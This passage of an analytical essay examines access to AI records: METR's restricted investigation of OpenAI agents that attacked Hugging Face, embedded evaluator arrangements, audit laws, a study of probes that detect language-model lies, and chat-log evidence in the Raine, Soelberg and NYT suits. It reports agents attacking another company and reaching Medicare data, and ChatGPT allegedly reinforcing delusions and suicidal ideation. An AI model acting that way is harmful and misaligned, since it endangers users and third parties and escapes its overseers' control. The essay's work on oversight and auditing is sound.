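OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report. The investigators' private version contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model.

In return, the investigators could describe the terms of their access and say whether OpenAI had removed anything important without a public explanation. They state at the start of their report that OpenAI had not, except where noted. This helps readers, who otherwise can't tell a harmless redaction from a damaging one, but they still have to trust the investigators' judgment of what was important.

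This arrangement was not unusually restrictive. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR had access to several companies' most capable internal models and to non-public information about how those companies used and monitored AI. METR wrote each company a private report, and the company approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

OpenAI also commented on the draft about Hugging Face, and the investigators revised its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in places. They acknowledge that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. This concern affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, they say, but they stand by their conclusions.

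### Competent but dependent

The third visit best shows both the investigators' skill and their dependence on OpenAI. They noticed that their data was incomplete, said so, and revised their findings substantially once they had more. For example, they had assumed that a recurring label on the message board referred to a phase of a project, and learned only on the third visit that it was the name of an agent that organised much of the work. If OpenAI had not invited them back, they would have had to publish with less than a quarter of the transcripts, and could only have warned readers about the gap.

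Time was also short. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's view that a full investigation, including the causes in training, could take weeks or months, but that a narrower one could give the public basic facts sooner, which is roughly what happened in the six days.

On the discussion forum LessWrong, a commenter under *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* called OpenAI's terms extremely restrictive and wanted access like that of the US National Transportation Safety Board. The board investigates plane crashes under a legal mandate and can subpoena records, so an airline cannot keep it away or choose which flight data it sees.

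Inviting outsiders still has some advantages. The company can let them in while its own investigation is under way, and its researchers may talk more freely than they would with lawyers preparing for a trial. Wijk and colleagues praise OpenAI's openness, and the public would know much less without their report. But a company can also decline to invite anyone, and it has the most reason to decline when its records would look worst, so the incidents that outsiders investigate by invitation are unlikely to be a fair sample.

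### Evaluators inside the companies

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged a more permanent arrangement, with independent evaluators placed inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same. Three days earlier, Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a British AI safety institute for testing.

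Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". But according to two unnamed people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication on 5 October, and feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to competitors. Anthropic told Reuters that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications. For firms it had not worked with before, Anthropic reserved the right to comment on and approve reports. OpenAI said that it wanted to redact confidential information but was not seeking approval of whole reports.

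The companies choose their evaluators. Anthropic's first was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting company Accenture. Nine months earlier, Anthropic (2025) had announced a partnership with Accenture to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude, Anthropic's model. Accenture makes money from helping businesses use the product that Faculty evaluates, so a harsh report could cost Accenture more than Faculty earns from the evaluation. Faculty may still do careful work.

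The pledges did not settle who would pay. Most evaluators are nonprofits, and CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) lists funding, access and reporting among the open questions. METR refused payment for the Hugging Face investigation, which removes one conflict of interest, but a nonprofit still needs funding to station staff at several companies for years.

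On 16 November, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that the assessors can get saved versions of models, source code, training data and conversations with staff, depending on what each evaluation needs. That is much more access than an ordinary user has, but each organisation has its own limits.

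Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons and will choose which employees Apollo may speak to. Transluce may use only the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. METR's assessment will be narrower than the one it proposed in October. Mother Jones is not neutral, since its parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but its account of METR's scope comes from a footnote in OpenAI's own announcement.

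Altman had promised "employee-like access". In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work. If an employee outside the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that no standards yet exist for such evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

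The restriction on interviews matters more because of a dispute in October. OpenAI dismissed three employees, and two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI said the employees had violated its rules on sensitive information, and it disputes Balesni's claim that colleagues are now afraid to speak, according to CNBC. Whoever is right, an employee who followed the dispute may hesitate to tell an assessor about a problem the documents do not mention.

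Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilot because it is voluntary and the partners are credible, but concludes that it does not meet Altman's pledge. That conclusion seems correct, though Apollo did obtain the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, so readers should at least be able to learn what it could not check.

### The accord and the state laws

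On 29 September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that the companies promised, among other things, to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. The one-page document does not specify how the reviews should work, so each company can pick its own auditor and negotiate payment and access. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary, so a company that withholds something from its auditor risks only its reputation.

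OpenAI cites the accord as one reason for its November pilot, so the promise may have had some effect. The promise is also easy for a company to meet, since the accord would not have required Altman's "employee-like access".

Illinois SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028, so a developer that refuses one will be breaking the law rather than a promise. How much this deters refusal depends on the penalty and how readily the state enforces the law. A legal duty also does not make the auditor independent. Listed companies must undergo financial audits, yet they normally choose and pay the auditor. If AI developers hire auditors the same way, they may prefer less demanding ones.

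In an annual audit, an auditor can check whether a developer follows its own safety procedures, but cannot reconstruct an incident from months earlier unless the developer has kept the transcripts.

California's AB 1405 provides for a register of AI auditors. The register would help a court or a journalist find out who is responsible for an audit report and decide whether to believe it. It does not determine who audits a particular company, fund the audit or give anyone access to records. A company that dislikes one registered auditor's demands could presumably look for another.

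California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", ITPro reports. The court has not ruled on these claims, but they raise the question of a wider pattern, which METR's investigation did not cover. The lawsuit also doesn't depend on an invitation from OpenAI, and the court can order the company to hand over records it would rather keep private.

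### How much access an audit needs

Goyal and colleagues tried to measure how much different kinds of access help an auditor. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as auditors. They varied how much of the audited model a probe could access, how many queries or transcripts it had, and how large it was, which stands for computing power. In some settings a probe received only the model's outputs, while in others it also received hidden layers, the intermediate calculations between input and output.

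One task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. Seeing inside the model reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while making more queries, with reasonably large probes, reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10. This makes sense because the gap is calculated from the model's outputs. The same should be true of how often a chatbot doubles a patient's dose. An outsider who wants to measure that rate needs permission to ask many questions more than access to the model's weights.

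Another task resembled a dispute over a provider's log. The developer reported either the model's real response to a query or its response to a different query, and the probe had to determine which. The paper scores the probe on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect detection. A probe given only the model's yes-or-no prediction scored about 0.5, regardless of how many queries or how much computing power it had. Each further level of access helped, except the middle hidden layer, but the average gains add up to a score of only about 0.69. The models were tiny, with only five inputs, and a long transcript contains more to cross-check than a yes or no. Still, an auditor who receives only what the developer reports may be unable to detect a substitution, and more queries or computing power may not help.

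The last task was to detect lies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Probes scored 0.90 on average with 3,000 transcripts and no access to the model's internals. They scored 0.92 with 100 transcripts and access to one hidden layer, and 0.98 with that layer and all 3,000 transcripts. Further layers added very little. If a company will not reveal the whole model, it might therefore agree with auditors to reveal one layer without losing much of the audit's value.

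The probes did much worse on kinds of lies that were not in their training data. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and for one kind of lie it was close to chance. More data often made this worse. An auditor therefore needs examples of the particular misbehaviour they want to detect, and for an agent that attacks another company, those examples are in the developer's incident records.

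By these results, METR's terms in August were too narrow to estimate how likely the behaviour was to recur, because the investigators could not query the main model at all. Credits for a different model could not make up for that. OpenAI's November terms look better for the technical questions the assessors have agreed to study, because they offer access to models in training as well as finished ones. But Goyal and colleagues did not vary who selects the records, whether auditors may interview staff, or how long an audit lasts, although they suggest that others could extend their method to logs, documents and audit length. They also knew the right answers in advance, which no real auditor does.

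More access to a model also does little to help assessors find an incident that the company has not noticed. ITPro lists flagged behaviours among the material that Apollo will receive. OpenAI did not learn of the Medicare access until August, so an assessor reviewing flagged behaviours in July would probably have found nothing about it. The assessor would have needed to search the records of agents that nobody had flagged, with something like the access to code and infrastructure that METR asked for in October.

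## Who holds the conversation in the wrongful-death suits against OpenAI

In a wrongful-death suit, relatives or an estate seek compensation from someone they hold responsible for a death. Several families have sued OpenAI this way over what ChatGPT told a person who later died. The lawyers who write the complaint can quote only from conversations they already have, even if a court later orders OpenAI to hand over its records. Two of these suits, both in San Francisco and run by the law firm Edelson PC, started from very different records.

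### The Raine family's copy

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI in August, alleging that the chatbot had encouraged him. They could draw on his chats in detail. Arshad (2025) reports in *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself* that Adam mentioned suicide 213 times, ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times, and OpenAI's systems found 377 messages that met the company's definition of self-harm content. The parents also allege that OpenAI could have stopped the conversations or flagged messages for human review but chose not to, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*.

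OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company called the death a tragedy but argued that a "full reading of his chat history" showed that ChatGPT had not caused it. OpenAI said that ChatGPT had directed Adam more than 100 times to seek help. It also said he had told the chatbot that he had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it.

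Both sides' figures can be correct. A message that refers someone to a suicide helpline will usually mention suicide, so some of the 1,275 mentions probably occurred in the referrals that OpenAI counts in its own favour. Neither total shows what ChatGPT wrote next, or whether a referral followed the messages that most needed one. Finding out requires reading the conversations in order. The Raines can do that, so when OpenAI quotes a helpful answer, they can check what came before and after it.

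Outsiders such as journalists and researchers may never get to read the full transcripts. A court can seal transcripts this private, so that the judge and both sides can read them but outsiders see only what each side quotes in public.

### What Stein-Erik Soelberg posted

Stein-Erik Soelberg used ChatGPT for months. Police said he killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, 83, and then himself in August 2025 at the home they shared in Connecticut. Adams never used ChatGPT, according to her estate. First County Bank, the estate's executor, sued OpenAI, Microsoft and Sam Altman on 11 December. The bank alleges that ChatGPT reinforced Soelberg's paranoid delusions and told him that his mother was watching him.

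The bank had mainly the chats that Soelberg had made public. *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’* (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025) describes several hours of YouTube videos in which he scrolls through his conversations with ChatGPT. It tells him that he isn't mentally ill and agrees that people are conspiring against him. The public chats don't include a specific conversation about killing his mother or himself. The bank alleges that OpenAI has declined to provide the full history.

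The videos are fairly good evidence of origin, because hours of scrolling are harder to fake than a screenshot and Soelberg posted them before a lawsuit gave anyone a motive to fake them. They are much weaker evidence of completeness. He chose what to film and presumably preferred passages that he thought proved him right, so ChatGPT may have disagreed with him in conversations he never posted.

This matters for one of the bank's main allegations, that ChatGPT never suggested he speak to a mental health professional. Proving that takes the whole chat history. OpenAI could disprove it with one message from its log, and the bank had no way to know in advance whether such a message existed. Jay Edelson, the bank's lead lawyer, told Courthouse News in *Bank sues OpenAI over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT conversations* (2025) that the chat logs "promise to document that pattern in detail", referring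 to a pattern of AI targeting people around the user. He may be right, but he made that prediction without the full logs.

Asking ChatGPT the same questions again would not show what it told Soelberg. He had used GPT-4o, which OpenAI replaced with GPT-5 four days after the deaths. Even the original model might answer a stranger differently. In the petition that led to San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), lawyers for seven other plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT stored intimate details about its users in a persistent memory. If so, an answer could depend on something the user had written weeks earlier in another chat, which a complete transcript of the later conversation might not include.

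### How each side can select

Suppose a user's history contains 2,000 answers, including 40 that reinforce a delusion and 60 that recommend seeing a doctor. His family can quote ten of the harmful answers, and the company can quote ten of the sensible ones. Every quotation would be accurate, but a jury that saw only one side's ten would badly misjudge the history.

If both sides have all 2,000 answers, each can correct the other. If only the company has them, it alone knows whether the unseen answers would help or hurt its case, and it can insist on a full reading or resist disclosure accordingly.

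OpenAI's positions in the two suits fit this pattern, but they are weak evidence of the motive. The Raines already had Adam's chats, so OpenAI could hardly keep them secret from his parents. It also made its argument in a formal answer, three months into the case. The refusal the bank complains about came before it sued, when no judge could limit who read the logs or how they used them. A company may refuse an informal request and still comply with a court order. Still, if quoted passages mislead without the full history, as OpenAI argued about Adam Raine, the same is true of Soelberg's chats, and the bank has a strong case for seeing all of them.

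Even with the full chat history, the two sides could still disagree about what it shows. OpenAI cites what Adam told ChatGPT about his earlier suicidal thoughts as evidence that he was already at risk. His parents could reply that the same messages show how much warning the company had. A transcript can establish what he wrote and when, but the jury would have to decide what caused his death.

### Access to a dead user's chats

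OpenAI justified its refusal by citing a separate confidentiality agreement, according to the bank's complaint as described in Dataconomy's *Lawsuit claims ChatGPT drove man to murder his mother and kill himself* (2025). How strong that reason is depends on who made the agreement and whether it still applies after the user's death. If OpenAI had promised Soelberg to keep his chats private, that would be a reason to refuse his mother's executor, but a much weaker reason to refuse his own. If the agreement was one that lawyers must sign before reading the chats, it would restrict how they use them but wouldn't stop OpenAI from disclosing them.

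In its public reply, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft, Sam Altman sued for wrongful death in murder-suicide case*, OpenAI called the situation "incredibly heartbreaking", promised to review the filings, and described its work on training ChatGPT to recognise distress, but did not mention the logs.

A provider does have reasons to be careful with a dead person's chats. They may reveal things about people who are still alive, and the request may come from someone the user would never have chosen to read them. Soelberg believed his mother was spying on him, and he would probably have hated her executor reading his conversations.

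The people closest to Soelberg also seem to want the conversations released. His son Erik publicly supported the claim by Adams's estate. Soelberg's own estate, represented by Emily Lyons, sued OpenAI in federal court on 29 December. Legal Newsline's *Murderer’s estate blames talks with ChatGPT for his crime* reports that lawyers were still seeking the transcripts from the days before the killing. OpenAI could have given the chats to Soelberg's estate if its only concern were that Adams's executor does not represent the user.

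The Raines do not face this difficulty, because they represent Adam, who was both the user and the person who died. In their *First Amended Complaint*, Matthew and Maria Raine sue for themselves and as Adam's "successors-in-interest", which means they also bring claims he could have brought if he had lived.

Privacy does not automatically defeat a request for chat logs in court. In the copyright litigation against OpenAI, a federal judge upheld an order on 5 January 2026 requiring the company to hand over 20 million anonymised logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026). The Soelberg request covers far fewer conversations, but anonymising them would not help, because both estates need to know that the words were Soelberg's.

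### The suits in 2026

Much of 2026 in the two San Francisco suits went to settling how the cases would be organised. The seven other plaintiffs had asked for one judge to hear the ChatGPT cases in California's state courts. OpenAI supported the request, but the Raines and First County Bank objected. On 3 February, Judge Stephen Murphy granted it for twelve cases, including the Raines' and the bank's.

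He also stayed all twelve cases until a trial judge took over, and barred new motions about discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side demands evidence from the other. Parties already disputing whether discovery responses were adequate still had to discuss them in good faith, but neither could ask a judge to order the other to provide more. Such a pause hurts a plaintiff who lacks the chat logs more than one who already has them.

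Coordination may help both families later. The lawyers who requested it expected to need terabytes of electronic records and depositions of at least 20 company staff to prepare the first eight cases, which included the Raines' but not the bank's. Coordination spares each family from doing that work alone. All eight cases concern GPT-4o, so the plaintiffs can also look for the same behaviour in different people's conversations. Finding it repeatedly would make a one-off answer a less plausible explanation. It would not show how often GPT-4o behaved that way with the public, because these plaintiffs sued after something went wrong.

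By August the cases had a trial judge, Ethan Schulman. On 4 August he approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, as MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports, and warned them to cooperate without undue delay. There was no public sign by then that OpenAI had produced Soelberg's full history or that a judge had ruled on whether it must. Neither suit appears to have had a trial date.

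The federal suit gives Soelberg's estate another way to seek the logs. OpenAI asked Judge Richard Seeborg to dismiss or pause it because of the state case, but he refused on 13 April. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* quotes his reasoning that whether GPT-4o caused Adams's death by encouraging harm to others is not necessarily the same question as whether it caused Soelberg's by encouraging self-harm. The estates may therefore rely on different passages, but they need the same chat history. If either court orders OpenAI to produce it, the company will find it harder to argue in the other that nobody should see it.

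### What a user could have kept

Soelberg could have exported his conversations from ChatGPT. An export made in June 2025 would have contained every chat he had not deleted, including any in which ChatGPT told him to get help, and would have been a much better record than his videos. But according to his estate, the conversations turned to his mother in July, so the export would have ended just before the most important ones. An export that covers a user's last days has to be made after the death by someone else with access to the account. The user could arrange that access by leaving the login details with a relative or a lawyer.

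A chat export helps only people who can get it. Adams had no chats of her own to save, and her estate says she did not know what ChatGPT was telling her son about her.

Because the exported file is easy to edit, the provider can accuse the family of altering it. A user can guard against this by sending a copy to a lawyer as soon as they make it, or by sending just the file's hash if they want to keep the contents private. Comparing the file with either one would reveal any later change. The user could still edit the file before sending the copy or hash, but few people would bother to forge a conversation before they had any dispute with the company.

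A family could also use an old export to check OpenAI's log. If OpenAI produced a history that lacked a conversation found in the export, it would have to explain the gap. An export held by a lawyer would be outside the company's control, unlike the records that METR's investigators compared.

A complete export contains only the conversation, while the provider's records can also show what the company did with it. Anyone with Adam Raine's chats can count how often he and ChatGPT mentioned suicide, but the figure of 377 messages reflects how OpenAI's own systems classified them. An export would probably not show when a system flagged a message, whether an employee looked at it, or which hidden instructions ChatGPT was following at the time. The Raines' case depends partly on whether OpenAI knew that Adam was in danger and could have stepped in. To prove that, they will need the company's internal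 records as well as his chats.

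## Twenty million chat logs in The New York Times v. OpenAI

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023, accusing them of using millions of news articles to train ChatGPT without permission. Other newspapers and a group of authors brought similar claims, and a federal court in Manhattan is handling the cases together. The newspapers also say that ChatGPT's answers sometimes reproduce their articles. Unlike the families in the wrongful-death suits, who need one person's conversations, the newspapers need to know how often ChatGPT does this across all users' conversations.

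If the plaintiffs had asked ChatGPT for their own articles and counted the copies, they would have learned how it responds to someone trying to extract an article. Its responses to ordinary users may be very different, and only OpenAI's logs contain the questions those users asked. Two judges handled the dispute over those logs. Ona Wang, a magistrate judge, rules on requests for evidence, and Sidney Stein, the district judge in charge of the case, reviews her rulings when a party objects.

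### The order to stop deleting

The newspapers first asked for logs in May 2024. In January 2025 they complained to Wang that OpenAI was deleting some of them, and asked her to order it to keep them all. She refused, but asked whether OpenAI could set aside the chats that users had deleted, or make them anonymous. OpenAI did not want a blanket duty to keep logs, citing its users' wishes and privacy laws around the world.

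By May, OpenAI had still not told her whether it would keep such chats without a court order, and the newspapers suggested in a letter that there were many. Wang's *Order* (2025), dated 13 May, required the company to preserve and separate all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law might require it.

Stein upheld this on 26 June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he thought it a "permissible inference" that some users delete chats because they may be using ChatGPT to infringe copyright. Most people probably delete chats for other reasons, such as embarrassment, but the newspapers were looking for something rare, so even a few users deleting chats because of infringement could distort the count.

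The order applied only from 13 May onward, so it could not bring back anything OpenAI had already deleted. For the earlier period, US federal courts apply a more general duty, which requires a party to take reasonable steps to keep relevant electronic records once it anticipates a lawsuit. If a party loses records by failing to do so, and nobody can replace them, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets the judge repair the harm to the other side. The judge may presume that the lost records were unfavourable only if the party meant to deprive its opponent of them.

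### From 1.4 billion logs to 20 million

OpenAI compresses old conversations before storing them, so only a few details, such as the date, are searchable. To find every mention of the Times, it would have to decompress and process billions of conversations. The two sides therefore agreed to use a sample, then argued about its size. According to OpenAI's brief of 10 December (OpenAI, 2025), the newspapers proposed more than 1.4 billion logs in May 2025, OpenAI offered up to 20 million in June, and the newspapers asked the court for 120 million before accepting 20 million. In August the newspapers sent OpenAI a list of nearly 20 million conversations, and the company began decompressing them and removing names and other identifying details.

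In October the newspapers asked for the whole sample, and OpenAI said it had never agreed to that. It offered to search the sample and hand over the conversations connected to the newspapers' work. The search would use agreed keywords and n-gram matching, which looks for sequences of words that also appear in an article. For everything else, OpenAI proposed classifiers, programs that sort conversations by type without anyone reading them.

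Wang's November *Order* granted the newspapers' request in full, whether or not OpenAI had agreed to it earlier. She asked why she should not follow a California case, Concord Music Group v. Anthropic, in which a judge had ordered Anthropic to give a music publisher an entire sample of 5 million records. OpenAI replied that Anthropic had volunteered the whole sample. If so, the case is weak support for forcing a company to hand over a whole sample when it objects. Wang gave fuller reasons in December, when she refused to reconsider.

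Stein affirmed her rulings on 5 January 2026. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* quotes his finding that they were "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law". Under that standard, he did not have to decide whether he would have made the same choice. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) adds that he found no legal authority requiring a court to pick the least burdensome form of disclosure. The authors suing OpenAI were to receive the same logs.

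Accounts differ on how large a share of all logs this was. Wang's December ruling, as quoted by OpenAI, put the total at tens of billions. If that means at least 20 billion, the sample is at most 0.1 percent. Lee (2026), in *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*, gives 0.5 percent, which would imply a total of only 4 billion. The higher figure may refer to a narrower group of logs, such as those from the sampled years, but Lee does not explain it. The discrepancy hardly affects the statistics, because the precision of a random sample this small relative to the whole depends almost entirely on the number of logs in it.

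### Why the court wanted the unrelated logs

Both sides expected nearly all of the 20 million conversations to have nothing to do with the newspapers. The newspapers and their expert estimated that between 0.001 and 0.006 percent of ChatGPT conversations were relevant to their works, or 200 to 1,200 logs in the sample. OpenAI asked why it should hand over the other 99.99 percent.

Wang's answer relied on OpenAI's defence that its use of the articles is fair use, an American rule that allows some copying without permission. Judges consider, among other things, whether the copying transforms the work and whether it harms the market for the original. OpenAI accepts that its defence depends partly on people using ChatGPT mostly for purposes unrelated to the newspapers. A request for a cake recipe is therefore evidence for OpenAI, and the newspapers are entitled to check how typical such requests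 are.

Unrelated logs may also help the newspapers. If someone asks ChatGPT what happened in the Senate, the summary may copy no article but still save them a visit to a newspaper's site. N-gram matching would not find that chat. A classifier might, but someone has to decide whether the chat counts as news or homework, and the newspapers cannot check that decision without reading the chat.

OpenAI's offer was still better than a simple keyword search. With agreed search terms and a known total of 20 million logs, n-gram matching, if done honestly, would give a fair estimate of how often ChatGPT copies articles word for word. But the newspapers would have to trust OpenAI's software to find everything, and could not easily test a new idea later. Data Privacy and Security Insider describes this as a shift of control to the party that runs the search.

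The same problem would arise with the heart medicine. A provider that searched its logs for "double your dose" would miss "take two tablets instead of one". If it reported 30 matches, outsiders could not tell whether the true number was 35 or 3,000. A researcher with a random sample could discover the second wording and search again.

### What 20 million logs can show

If ChatGPT gives a particular answer in one conversation per million, a random sample of 20 million conversations should contain about 20 cases. About 95 percent of such samples would contain between 12 and 29. The probability of finding none is about e^−20, or two in a billion.

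If the answer never appears in the sample, its true rate could still be above zero. If the rate is p, the probability that a sample of n logs contains no case is (1 − p)^n, or roughly e^(−pn). Setting this equal to 5 percent gives pn ≈ 3, so the 95 percent upper bound on the rate is about 3 in 20 million, or one in 6.7 million. At that rate, 20 billion conversations would contain about 3,000 cases.

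The table applies the same arithmetic to the sample sizes raised in the dispute, including the 5 million records in the Anthropic case. The last column uses the newspapers' lower estimate, that one conversation in 100,000 is relevant to their works.

| Logs in sample | Expected cases at one per million | Upper bound if none appears | Expected relevant logs, with 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 5 | 1 in 1.7 million | 50 ± 28% |
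| 20 million | 20 | 1 in 6.7 million | 200 ± 14% |
| 120 million | 120 | 1 in 40 million | 1,200 ± 6% |
| 1.4 billion | 1,400 | 1 in 467 million | 14,000 ± 2% |

Lee reports that OpenAI called 20 million logs "surely more than enough". OpenAI was probably right for estimating how often ChatGPT reproduces the newspapers' work. Six times as many logs would narrow the margin of error from 14 to 6 percent, which is unlikely to decide a lawsuit. A larger sample would help more with rarer answers.

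A rate of one dangerous answer per million conversations can still be significant. If one conversation in 10,000 is about how much heart medicine to take, the sample of 20 million would contain about 2,000 of these. Twenty dangerous answers among them would be one per million overall, but would mean that one in every 100 people who asked got bad advice. Counting the unrelated logs gives the overall rate, but a court concerned about patients would want the rate among patients.

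The bounds also apply only to the population sampled. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reports that OpenAI described the sample as random, covering December 2022 to November 2024 and excluding business, education and API customers. The law firm Anderson Kill notes that the sample also leaves out deleted and temporary chats. OpenAI also says the newspapers chose the conversations, which fits its description only if they chose at random. They chose from a list that OpenAI had compiled, so a conversation missing from that list could not be selected.

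A chatbot can also change a lot over the two years the logs cover. If the logs were spread evenly, each month would supply about 830,000. Finding no cases of a fault that existed in only one month's version would give an upper bound of about one in 280,000 for that month, much weaker than the one in 6.7 million for all the logs.

### The people in the sample

Most of the people whose conversations OpenAI had to hand over are not parties to the lawsuit and had no opportunity to object. Some of them had written about private matters. OpenAI's December brief gives the examples of someone drafting an intimate letter to a partner, asking about their immigration status or managing their finances. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, wrote "Your private conversations are yours" in a public post quoted in *OpenAI Balks at Order to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (Soni and Coyer, 2025).

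Removing names does not solve the privacy problem. OpenAI says its software removes names, contact details and identifying numbers, but was never meant to remove private information that doesn't identify anyone. A detailed account of an illness may remain almost intact, and its details may together identify the writer. In 2006 AOL released the search queries of 650,000 users without their names, and two Times reporters identified one of them.

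OpenAI also relied on Securities and Exchange Commission v. Rajaratnam, in which a federal appeals court said that a judge should have limited the disclosure of wiretapped calls to the relevant ones. The court also held that a protective order, which restricts what the parties may do with evidence, was not enough because the parties would still hear the calls. Stein distinguished that case because the government had recorded people secretly and perhaps illegally, whereas ChatGPT's users gave their words to OpenAI voluntarily. This distinction explains why OpenAI may lawfully hold the chats, but it is a less convincing reason to show them to others, since a user who tells a chatbot about a miscarriage has not chosen to tell a newspaper's lawyers.

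OpenAI also complained of a double standard, because Wang had refused to make the Times hand over its own employees' AI logs. *Discoverability of AI Data* (Susskind, 2026) reports that Wang found those logs irrelevant to the central issue. She also estimated that checking about 80,000 entries for legally privileged material would take over 1,300 hours and cost more than $1 million. So the two rulings did not depend on privacy alone. Still, the Times had lawyers to argue for keeping its logs private, while the ChatGPT users had only OpenAI, which had its own reasons to resist. OpenAI is also poorly placed to defend its users' privacy. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* covers a proposed class action alleging that staff at outside companies read users' conversations without their consent. No court appears to have tested that claim.

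The judges accepted that the users' concerns were sincere but thought three safeguards were enough: the small sample, the removal of identifying details and the protective order. The small sample protects people whose chats are not in it. If it is 0.1 percent of all logs, someone with 1,000 stored conversations has about a 63 percent chance of having at least one included. The protective order gives lawyers and experts a strong reason not to leak a chat, but they may still read it, and the order would not deter a thief who broke into their computers. OpenAI's plan would have exposed far fewer people, but the newspapers would have had to rely on OpenAI's search.

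A neutral expert could perhaps have held the sample, run each side's searches, and shown the lawyers only the results and enough surrounding text to check them. This would have cost more and taken longer, but it would have given the newspapers most of the statistical benefit without giving them access to all 20 million conversations.

### Another 88 million logs and a motion for sanctions

In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs. According to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026), the logs predate a filter that OpenAI installed to stop ChatGPT from repeating protected books and articles. They could therefore show how the model behaved without the filter, which later logs might not. *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) describes them as "recently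 discovered", although the newspapers had been asking for logs for almost two years by then. Even an honest company can lose track of its data, and a court can only order it to disclose records that somebody knows about.

That month Wang put off deciding on a request for sanctions. On 9 July the newspapers filed another request. Their main accusations, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*, are that OpenAI deleted ChatGPT logs and concealed for two years that it had tools to search for their content in its training data and in ChatGPT's answers. Stanciuc (2026), in *News outlets ask judge to sanction OpenAI in copyright case*, reports that they rely partly on an OpenAI employee's recent sworn testimony, which they say contradicts the company. Darth Sahara (2026), in *OpenAI оказалась под угрозой жёстких санкций из-за сокрытия улик*, on the Russian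 technology site iXBT, reports their further claims that OpenAI hid existing samples of tens of millions of chats and made the data it produced unfit for analysis.

OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false", according to World IP Review's *NYT accuses OpenAI of lying and destroying evidence*. It formally opposed the motion on 14 August, arguing that it had not violated a preservation order or misrepresented its ability to search for copyrighted material (Moreno, 2026, Law360). Neither judge appears to have ruled on the motion since.

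Parts of both accounts could be true. If OpenAI deleted logs before 13 May 2025, it may have complied with Wang's order and still breached the general duty to preserve evidence. Its archive may also have been as hard to search as it said, while a smaller sample that it had already decompressed was easy to search. In that case, the newspapers would have spent months negotiating over a sample without knowing that another one existed.

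### What missing or altered logs would do to the count

If 20 of the 20 million logs contained a copied article, the estimated rate would be one per million. If an accident destroyed a random half of the logs, about 10 copies would remain among 10 million logs, so the estimate would be about the same but less precise. If someone deleted only the 20 logs with copies, the estimate would fall to zero, and nobody would notice the loss from the size of the files because 19,999,980 logs would remain.

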